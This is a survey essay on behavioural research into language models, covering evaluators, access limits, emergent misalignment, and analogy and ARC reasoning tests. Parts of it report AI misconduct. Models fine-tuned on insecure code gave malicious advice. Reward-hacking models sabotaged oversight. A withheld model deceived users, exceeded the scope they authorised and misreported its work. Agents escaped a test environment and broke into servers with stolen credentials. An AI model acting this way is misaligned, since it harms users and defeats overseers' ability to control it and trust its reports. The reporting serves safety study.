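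Some behaviours have persisted across changes in architecture. Researchers once had to add a special mechanism to older networks so that they would copy unfamiliar names from an article into a summary. Transformers copy without being designed to, and researchers have found copying in LSTMs as well. In 2017 Belinkov and Bisk found that spelling mistakes badly disrupt translation programs. Transformers have the same weakness, apparently because of how they split words into pieces. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that language models pass through the same stages of behaviour during training, whatever their design, data or size. Its comparison includes models without attention, which makes it about the closest thing so far to a real Newformer test.

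Other findings soon go out of date. Holtzman and colleagues complain that companies often fix embarrassing behaviour without telling anyone, so a researcher who publishes a way of getting past a chatbot's safeguards may find that it no longer works a month later. That doesn't mean the study failed, just as a report of faulty brakes doesn't fail when the manufacturer repairs them. The general weakness may remain, too. Biecek and colleagues cite red-teaming research in which larger models got better at resisting known attacks but were still vulnerable to new ones.

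Whether a finding still holds for newer models can depend on how someone states it. On the new CIFAR-10 pictures, a method from before the deep learning boom lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy and the best recent network lost 2.9, so the weakness seems nearly gone. But the network's error rate almost tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent, while the older method's less than doubled, from 14.4 to 26.9 percent.

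### Old models that people still use

Biecek and colleagues argue that researchers abandon models long before users do. They write that incentives are "skewed toward training new models" and that interest in a model's behaviour drops sharply once another model passes it on a leaderboard. They don't measure the drop, but they give figures for continued use. CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates pictures to text, gets over 19 million downloads a month, and all versions of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper together get more than 10 million. These figures don't show how many users the models have, since one automated system can download the same model many times, but they do suggest that the models are still in use.

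Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1 percent of transcriptions by the speech recognition model Whisper contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said, and that 38 percent of these inventions were harmful in some way, such as by adding violence or false authority. At those rates, a hospital that transcribes 1,000 recordings a day would get about ten with invented text, about four of them harmful. A better model doesn't help the hospital until the hospital switches to it.

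Biecek and colleagues also turn the argument about expiry against benchmark work. Knowing how to score well on a benchmark is useless once the field retires it, which happens often. They contrast this with the induction head, a component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. If a story mentions "Captain Okafor" and the word "Captain" comes up again, an induction head favours "Okafor". They say that researchers discovered induction heads in GPT-2 and that these heads remain relevant to understanding GPT-4, whereas the benchmarks GPT-2 mastered in 2019 do not.

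They give no source for the claim about GPT-4, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI hasn't released the model's parameters. Both models are also Transformers, so the example doesn't contradict Holtzman's point about explanations tied to one architecture. The comparison is also a little unfair to builders. Scores go out of date, but techniques such as Adam and batch normalisation have outlasted many generations of models, so it would be fairer to compare lasting techniques with lasting findings.

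Biecek and colleagues think a thorough audit of one model could be as informative as Brenda Milner's study of a patient known as H.M., which lasted over fifty years. The case revealed that the hippocampus, a part of the brain, is essential for forming lasting memories. Averaging over many patients with different injuries would have blurred this effect.

The analogy with H.M. works only as far as models resemble each other. Studying H.M. taught doctors about everyone's memory because nearly everyone has a hippocampus that does the same job. Trained models have no such common anatomy, although Recht and colleagues noticed that networks of the same broad type made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10. Biecek and colleagues accept that single cases suggest hypotheses and that researchers need to study groups to find out how general those hypotheses are. Researchers were also able to study H.M.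 for half a century, but they can't expect a commercial chatbot to stay available that long.

Biecek and colleagues answer several objections to making "model science" a discipline. They agree that the idea isn't new, crediting Rahwan and colleagues among others, and that benchmarks have driven progress, but they consider benchmarks insufficient. They answer the complaint that each part of the discipline already exists by saying that, in their experience, people who interpret vision models often don't know who is doing the closest work on language models. They concede that merging research communities too early could dilute expertise, but say they want a common forum like the Society for Neuroscience, which left the specialities within neuroscience intact.

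The remaining objection is that extensive testing might make models safe enough without anyone understanding how they work internally. Biecek and colleagues answer that testers can cover only situations they think of, and that a model may behave well because it has learned to recognise a test. These are fair points in favour of interpretability, but both problems also limit behavioural studies.

One proposal for a public catalogue of findings about models doesn't list the objection that findings expire, but the catalogue could help measure how serious that objection is. Each entry would record one finding about one version of a model. If researchers repeated every entry's test on the next version, the catalogue would show how often findings still hold, and which kinds do.

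## Who studies trained models now and what they gain by it

Doctoral students could once train competitive models instead of studying somebody else's, but most universities can no longer do this with large language models. In 2023, three years after GPT-3 came out, Holtzman and colleagues noted that most laboratories still couldn't afford to train a model at its level. The computing alone would have cost a private company with its own engineers about half a million dollars. Questioning a finished model is far cheaper. At a hypothetical price of one cent per answer, 10,000 answers would cost $100, a five-thousandth of the computing cost of training.

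In the multitask model of a researcher's month, the researcher spends more time on understanding when benchmark work becomes more expensive, much as they do when its reward is cut. Holtzman and colleagues take a less positive view of the result, writing that researchers who can't retrain a model to find out which ingredients matter are left with "mere behavior".

Universities kept publishing method papers after the change in cost, which made cheap new methods more attractive as well as behavioural studies. A small group can still invent a way of wording prompts or connecting a model to other software. It can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset.

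### Universities and journals

University machine learning groups still publish mainly at the large conferences, and accepted papers and citations still count towards researchers' next jobs. The biggest change is that many of these groups now study open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes, because they can keep a copy, look inside it and fine-tune it. Biecek and colleagues report that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 700 million times by late 2025 and had made over 180,000 new models from them. A finding about such a model has a much larger potential audience than one about a network that only its inventor ran.

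Cognitive and social scientists have different career incentives than machine learning researchers. Psychology and law departments give credit for journal articles, and the reviewers of those articles have no reason to ask for a new architecture. McCoy and colleagues published their experiments with shift ciphers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a general science journal. Biecek and colleagues describe a study by Dahl and others, whose team included legal scholars. The team asked language models checkable questions about American federal court cases, and the results are useful to lawyers even if nobody ever fixes the models. GPT-4 invented something in 58 percent of its answers and Llama 2 in 88 percent, at a time when people were saying that such models could pass the bar exam.

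General science journals favor results that matter to many readers, so the popularity of chatbots helps researchers who study them publish there. Biecek and colleagues report that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, who send it over 2.5 billion queries a day. A fault that affected one query in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day. But journals are slow, and the developer has usually replaced the model by the time an article appears.

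### Evaluators, governments and developers

Several non-profit organisations now study models full time. METR tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks without help. Apollo Research looks for deception and for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer doesn't want. Transluce, which Jacob Steinhardt co-founded, builds tools for examining what models do and why. These organisations publish mostly on their own websites and as preprints, and developers include some of their results in the documents that accompany a new model. Their staff need conference papers less than they need donors who think the work matters and developers who will give them access to models. They can succeed with a careful measurement that has no technical novelty if it changes somebody's decision. Donors who worry about catastrophes may prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones, but that is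 a guess.

Governments have their own testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Their staff are salaried and write mainly for ministers and security agencies, so they can spend months on a test that conference reviewers would not consider novel. Governments also set the testers' priorities. The British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security, which gave it less reason to study ordinary faults.

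The developers know the most about their models because their employees can inspect the parameters, training data and conversations with users, and can test a model before anyone else has it. These employees gain a salary, a safer product and sometimes a publication, but the employer decides what to publish. OpenAI also brings in outsiders and says they protect the company against "self-confirmation", its staff's tendency to find what they already believe.

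### Emergent misalignment

Truthful AI, a non-profit that Owain Evans started in Berkeley, California, in 2022, made one of the best-known behavioural findings about language models. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that the discovery was an accident. To test whether models can describe their own tendencies, the team had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of people who preferred a 50 percent chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. The examples never contained words like "risk", yet the model then described its decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking".

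Next the researchers collected 6,000 programming requests, such as writing a function that copies a file, and paired each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data labelled the code as unsafe. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before training on these pairs, but did so more than 80 percent of the time afterwards. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of its code out of 100, it answered 15. It rated its own alignment, meaning how well it matched human values and goals, at 40.

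Jan Betley, one of the researchers, mentioned this to his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused. The team then tried harmless questions and learned much more from them. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the model answered that AIs should enslave humans. It suggested electrocution as a cure for boredom and advised a user who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze.

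Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. On a small set of selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original GPT-4o. On a larger set, the rate was 5.9 percent. At that rate, a tester who collected ten independent answers would have a 54 percent chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

The researchers varied the experiment to find out what caused the malicious answers. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests gave far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions than models trained on insecure code, so the effect wasn't simply a loss of safety training. When users in the training data said they wanted the insecure code for educational purposes, the researchers found no broad misalignment, which suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as the code itself. Training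 on lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and 1488, also produced malicious answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo was affected less than GPT-4o, and the small GPT-4o mini hardly at all unless the researchers asked it for code. An open-weight Qwen model also showed the effect.

This is a behavioural study, even though the team altered the models before testing them, because they found a regularity in the outputs of trained models. They did not beat an earlier score or propose a new technique. They posted the paper in February 2025, presented it at ICML that summer and published a version in Nature in January 2026.

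Other groups soon followed. In June 2025, researchers at Imperial College London reported that models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips gave malicious answers up to 40 percent of the time, and were more coherent than the models in the original experiment. The same month, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers led to broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked how to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

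The OpenAI team could also examine GPT-4o's internal activity. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into components that people can often interpret, and compared 2.1 million of them before and after fine-tuning. One component, which the researchers called a "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Turning it up made the original model misbehave, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Researchers without access to GPT-4o's parameters did related work on Qwen. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Soligo and colleagues found a single pattern of internal activity that produced up to 50 percent misaligned answers when they added it to a normal model. Removing it from a misaligned model eliminated the misalignment.

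Wang and colleagues found that after a model had learned from insecure code, fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples removed all the misalignment their test could detect. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such repairs may only hide the problem. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models did well on the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data, for instance by asking for the answer as Python code.

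Mixing the good and bad examples had a similar result. In one experiment, 20 percent of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this mix gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The next table shows the results of training on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversation, then asking the same questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as code.

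| Model | Misaligned answers without the instruction (up to 90% insecure code) | With it (20% insecure code) | With it (90% insecure code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A tester who used only the standard questions would have approved nearly all of these models. Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the training data in which users request insecure code for educational purposes. GPT-4.1 trained on that data showed misalignment that the original team had missed, when the test question mentioned an educational purpose.

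This directly affects at least one developer, Anthropic, which has used "inoculation prompting" when training its commercial models. Developers using this method tell the model during training that a bad behaviour, such as cheating on a coding task, is acceptable in this case, so that it doesn't learn to behave badly in general. Dubiński and colleagues found that this also left some misalignment, which even an instruction with the opposite meaning could trigger. This misalignment was smaller when they trained a model on its own answers or included written reasoning, both of which are closer to what Anthropic probably does.

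All these experiments used artificial data, and the results may be milder in practice. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for cheating on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Researchers are still working out why some questions draw worse answers than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning helps predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards.

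### Whether the case refutes the critics

Emergent misalignment is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that reviewers require a paper to beat earlier results. One of the conferences the critics complain about accepted it, Nature published it, and one of the largest AI companies repeated and extended the work within about four months. A small group could also run the experiment, because OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service and the dataset had only 6,000 short examples.

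The case is weaker evidence about the average behavioural study. People remember it because the result was strange, just as they remember the methods that won by the largest margin. Nobody knows how many other teams fine-tuned a model on something odd, found no change anywhere else and wrote nothing. Nakkiran and Belkin suggested that reviewers imagine an experiment coming out the other way. If Betley and colleagues had found that training a model on insecure code affects only the code it writes, the result would have been reassuring and worth knowing, but Nature probably wouldn't have published it. The case shows that reviewers will reward a behavioural finding if it is surprising and frightening enough, which still leaves most careful measurements at a disadvantage.

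The researchers' circumstances also mattered. Staff at Truthful AI, a safety organisation, could drop their original question and spend months on an accidental finding. A doctoral student with a conference deadline and a half-finished method might have noted the odd answers and moved on. Some of the follow-up work also included a tool or a remedy, so it is weaker evidence of how reviewers treat a finding on its own.

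### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

Findings about a model's behaviour can now lead a company to withhold it despite good scores. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The decision followed concerns researchers raised during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had earlier described Astra as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and several other kinds of work.

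Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Neither has much to do with how well a model completes a task, so a model that ignored its limits but finished the job perfectly would get full marks on a conventional benchmark.

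The people who ran those tests helped stop a major release, and few conference papers have that kind of influence. OpenAI may also have had political reasons to be careful. In July a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three weeks before the announcement, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had sent OpenAI a letter asking about that incident and whether technical changes to Astra would make it harder to oversee. Without the detailed results, outsiders also can't judge how much worse the model was.

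### What outsiders can't get at

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra also shows how much depends on access. Outsiders can send prompts to a closed model and record its answers, but they can't look at its parameters or training data. That is enough to find out what the model does, but often not to explain how it came to do it. Researchers at Truthful AI could fine-tune GPT-4o because OpenAI allowed it, but only people at OpenAI could examine its internal activity. If the company stopped selling fine-tuning for a model, outsiders could no longer run this sort of experiment on it.

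Closed models also change. Holtzman and colleagues complain that developers frequently withdraw them, that their behaviour can change from one day to the next, and that they sometimes give different answers to the same prompt even with settings that should remove randomness. Suppose a researcher tests polite prompts on Monday and rude ones on Friday, and the developer updates the model on Wednesday. The update could account for any difference in the results. Sending both kinds of prompt every day would make the comparison fair, but nobody could repeat Monday's tests after the update. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users about three days' notice that it was withdrawing an early code-writing model, also called Codex, that many researchers had relied on. After complaints, it kept the model available through a programme for researchers.

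Terms of use are another obstacle. They commonly forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards, which is what red teams try to do, so a researcher doing this may lose account access before finishing the work. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in 2024 asking developers to promise legal and technical protection for good-faith testing. Some companies also restrict using a model's answers to train competing models. A researcher who fine-tunes an open-weight model on those answers to study the result may be unsure whether this restriction applies.

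Non-profit evaluators can get better access than the public, but the developer sets the terms. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether people could fine-tune its open-weight gpt-oss models to cause harm. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had checked the text of the review before publication, and said this had not changed the review's conclusions. OpenAI did ask METR to remove one passage about how the company had responded to one of METR's recommendations. The passage compared the published version of OpenAI's paper with an earlier draft, and OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The cut was small and METR told readers about it, but it removed evidence about whether outside advice makes a difference.

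Limited data can be a bigger problem than wording. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Senator Blumenthal's office asks in its letter why the company gave METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, data from only a limited period, and whether they had unrestricted access to the logs for the whole incident. These are a critic's questions, not findings. But investigators who see only part of a record can describe what the agents did during that part and can't rule out that something worse happened before or after.

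Fees create a similar dependence, because an evaluator paid by a developer has a reason not to annoy it, even if nobody applies pressure. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Refusing payment doesn't remove the dependence on access, because a developer can decline to invite a critical evaluator back.

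### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who deal with outside evaluators have more to lose. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published a letter they had sent to the company's leadership and safety oversight groups, and OpenAI replied the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both accounts.

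Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no further details, and that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing any material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

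OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust. It said of the researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't specify what the researchers had shared.

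Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without seeing the messages. A company can legitimately withhold some information from an outside evaluator, such as customers' data or security flaws it hasn't fixed yet. But an evaluator can't investigate much if the staff who know what happened are afraid to explain it. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, other employees may now share less than the rules allow, because people who are unsure what is permitted are often overly cautious. They may also overestimate the risk of speaking, as structural biologists did when they put their chance of being scooped at several times the actual rate.

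### Questions without a sponsor

Some questions don't suit any of these groups well. One is how using a chatbot for years affects people, including the addiction and relationships that were missing from the papers Strauss and colleagues counted. A proper study would follow users and a comparison group for a long time, while the developer changed the product every few months. It would also need conversations that are mostly on the developer's servers. A machine learning student would get one paper from it, perhaps after graduating, and an evaluator concerned with catastrophes would have more urgent work. Psychologists and public health researchers have more experience and patience with such studies, so they are the most likely to do this one, if they can get the data.

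Researchers also know less about deployed systems than about the models inside them. A commercial chatbot combines a model with instructions the user can't see, a memory of earlier conversations, a search engine and filters that block some answers. Testing the model through a programming interface leaves out most of this. Businesses add their own instructions and data, and a fault that occurs only in one bank's customer-service bot may be invisible to everyone outside the bank.

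People have derived 180,000 models from Qwen, often by changing it for a narrow purpose, and Betley and colleagues showed that narrow changes can have broad effects. Testing one of these models thoroughly would take about as much work as testing a famous model, but far fewer people would care about the result. It might be better to test a random sample, which would at least show how often such changes go wrong.

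Models that are no longer sold are also easy to neglect. Researchers can still run old open-weight models, though reviewers may question the choice. They often can't run old closed models, so nobody outside the company can check earlier findings or trace how a behaviour developed from one version to the next, which corresponds to Tinbergen's question about evolution. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it didn't promise outsiders access to them. GPT-6.1 Astra is even harder to study because it was never on sale. Only OpenAI can compare it with other versions to find out why one model deceives people more than its predecessor.

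## Novelty and replication within behavioural research

Researchers with access to a model can look for a behaviour nobody has reported or check one that somebody else has. If reviewers prefer novelty, most researchers will look for new behaviours, and many first reports will go unchecked. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raised this problem in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025. In the written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she says that AI conferences often look down on work that repeats or extends earlier findings. Reviewers call it "incremental" or "lacking novelty", and either label usually gets a paper rejected.

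Like Lipton and Steinhardt, Mitchell argues from experience and gives no rejection rates. NeurIPS also gave Mitchell one of its largest audiences for this criticism of its culture, though invited talks don't go through the same review as papers. Still, Mitchell's complaint goes further than those from 2018. If Mitchell is right, persuading conferences to accept more behavioural studies would not be enough, because the conferences could fill up with surprising findings that nobody had tried to disprove.

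### Six principles from the study of babies and animals

Psychologists who study infants and animals can't assume that a subject who passes a test does so the way an adult would. Mitchell thinks the same caution applies to language models, and recommends six principles.

| Principle | One of Mitchell's examples |
|---|---|
| Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in other beings | A monkey that seems to be smiling is terrified |
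| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments | A horse that seemed to do arithmetic |
| Vary the test items | Letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet |
| Be curious about how the subject gets its answers | Asking a model to state the rule it used |
| Distinguish competence from performance | A baby may know that a hidden toy still exists but be unable to search for it |
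| Analyse errors and accept negative results | GPT-4 makes more mistakes when the right answer is an unlikely string of words |

Mitchell has personal reasons to value negative results. As a graduate student, Mitchell helped design a computer experiment to confirm their adviser's widely published hypothesis about genetic algorithms, which are programs that evolve solutions to problems. The experiment didn't support the hypothesis, and the students published a series of papers about why. Later, Mitchell failed to replicate a study by a scientific hero, which led to some of Mitchell's most influential work. These stories show that a negative result can help a career, but not that it usually does, because people whose negative results went unpublished seldom give keynotes.

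Mitchell also reports that researchers who publish deflating explanations get called "AI deniers" and are told their results aren't worth publishing because AI is improving so fast.

### A horse and some puppets

In 1904 admirers called Clever Hans, a German horse, the first thinking animal. Hans answered questions about arithmetic, clocks and playing cards by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected a trick, but Hans could answer even when his trainer was away, and an official inquiry declared the abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. He had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed, even when Pfungst tried to keep a straight face.

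Trained models can pick up similar cues. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, also by Mitchell, describes a network that classified skin lesions accurately. But it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors had often measured the malignant ones.

Mitchell's other case took much longer to resolve. In 2007 researchers showed infants a puppet play in which a circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up in one episode, and a square pushed it down in another. Almost all the infants then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help. They had also run controls to test simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement.

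In 2012 a second group, led by Scarf, noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill after the triangle had helped it. When the researchers made it bounce only after the square had pushed it down, infants preferred the square. When the circle bounced in both episodes, they split evenly. Hamlin, the first author of the 2007 paper, replied in 2015 that small differences in the new puppet shows might have hidden what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, 37 laboratories published a joint replication with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

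Mitchell rightly presents this as healthy science, but the original claim had stood for 17 years. Psychology has its own problems with incentives, as Smaldino and McElreath's evidence on underpowered studies shows, but Mitchell recommends borrowing psychologists' training in thinking of alternative explanations, such as the bounce.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

If "abcd" changes to "abce", what should "ijkl" change to? Most people say "ijkm". In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of problem of this kind, and concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy. But GPT-3's training data contained the alphabet many times, and perhaps such puzzles too. In their *Response* (2023), Hodel and West noted that the original team had acknowledged this possibility, and reported that GPT-3 failed simple variants that people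 could solve.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) first repeated the original experiments and got similar scores for GPT-3. Then they made new alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or by using symbols such as % and &. In one alphabet, b and u had swapped places, so replacing the last letter of "qrst" with the next one gives "qrsb". Lewis and Mitchell gave problems using these alphabets to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

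On simple problems, people did well in every alphabet, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply when the alphabet was changed. The models could usually name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the instructions. The gap between people and models shrank on harder problems, where both did badly even with the normal alphabet. In a puzzle with a grid of numbers, moving the blank square lowered the models' accuracy but not people's, and replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either.

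The original team defended its conclusion in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), which answered early versions of these criticisms with evidence that language models can handle scrambled alphabets. The models did better when they could run computer code for tasks such as counting. Letting them run code is a fair use of Mitchell's own fifth principle, because a model might understand an analogy and still lose track of letter positions in an unfamiliar alphabet.

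For the best models, the newest results support the defenders. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 problems each in one scrambled alphabet. Half of the problems used strings of neighbouring letters, and the other half used strings of every second letter.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Every second letter |
|---|---|---|
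| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In Webb and colleagues' earlier study, people got 51.5 percent of the harder kind of problems right. GPT-5.4 scored far above that and GLM-5.3 well below it, so the old finding no longer describes language models in general. However, Long and colleagues reused the test from the earlier study, and some models may have trained on it by now.

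Researchers have argued over these puzzles for more than three years, with each side designing experiments to answer the other. Mitchell considers such exchanges rare in AI. The debate has outlasted the models that prompted it, but anyone can still use the scrambled alphabet to test new ones.

### Right answers and unintended rules

Mitchell's other AI case uses a puzzle called ARC. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier version with 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports scores of 91 percent for people and 25 percent for GPT-4.

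Two years later the gap had closed. OpenAI's o3 solved 77 percent of the puzzles when researchers gave it the colours as numbers, compared with 73 percent for people on their first attempt. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) also asked each model to state its rule. The correct rule for one puzzle was to remove the top and bottom objects, and a person wrote almost exactly that. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary, and it gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

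According to Mitchell's post, models that got a grid right stated the intended rule about 70 percent of the time, and people about 90 percent. The revised paper makes the comparison less clear, because some of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. About 27 percent of o3's and Gemini's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did 19 percent of those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 7 percent of people's. Another 19 percent of the people's rules couldn't be classified. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be 26 percent, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since people's rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' did.

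An unintended rule isn't necessarily bad either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an open dispute over whether a model must use humanlike strategies to have an ability. People also saw colours while the models received numbers, and people might take numerical shortcuts too if they were given numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They argue that a high score doesn't establish humanlike abstraction, and the evidence for that is good.

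Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When the researchers gave o3 pictures instead of numbers, it stated the intended rule for 40 percent of puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29 percent, partly because the models misjudged the size of the grids.

Later models still depend partly on the number code. When the same team replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as ? and @, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77 and 81 percent in two runs to 63 and 67 percent.

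In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether models could use a rule in five ways: writing a program for it, judging which new examples followed it, inventing an example, repairing a faulty one and working backwards from an output. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 percent of ordinary ARC puzzles. These three models and two others each passed all five tests on between 21 and 58 percent of puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, the range was 1 to 8 percent.

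Some of this drop comes from combining the tests, because a model with an 85 percent chance of passing each of five unrelated tests would pass all five only 44 percent of the time. To allow for this, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Using five different kinds of test exposed a failure in 25.5 percent of trials, compared with 20.2 percent when they repeated one kind five times, so the variety helped only modestly. The team ran most models at low reasoning effort. They also didn't give the five tests to a sample of people, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. Lewis and Mitchell's study was stronger in this respect.

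The wider test also changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 scored 63 percent on ordinary puzzles, below MiniMax M2.5's 73 percent, but passed all five tests almost twice as often. Hardt's case for benchmarks relies on rankings staying the same when the data change, whereas here the researchers kept the same puzzles and changed what they asked about them.

### One attempt or many

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A vocabulary quiz in tiny print would have poor construct validity because it partly tests eyesight. Mitchell argues that most AI benchmarks lack construct validity because their scores seldom predict how well a model does real work. A review of language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues likewise found weaknesses in definitions, tasks and scoring that undermine the conclusions people draw.

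Reliability is part of the problem, because most published scores come from a single attempt at each question. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to every question and calculated the chance that four of them, picked at random, would all be right. If c of the six are right, that chance is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

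| Right answers out of six | Score for one attempt | Score for four attempts in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |

The researchers score a family of four similar questions by multiplying the four results. A model with one wrong answer out of 24 would therefore average 96 percent on single attempts but score 33 percent on the family.

The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on single attempts and averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter measure, which required them to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. The larger gap is more useful to someone who wants to automate a task and stop checking the results.

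People answered 90.8 percent of the original questions (one per family) correctly, which is below the best models' score for a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask anyone to answer the same question repeatedly or to try the variants, so the stricter measure has no human comparison.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), a team that included Beger and Yi, found similar inconsistency in ARC-style puzzles. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, they generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids that follow the same rule. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open-weight models they tested, solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. With the usual one to three test grids, it would often have passed puzzles whose rules it couldn't apply reliably. The team didn't test the leading commercial models.

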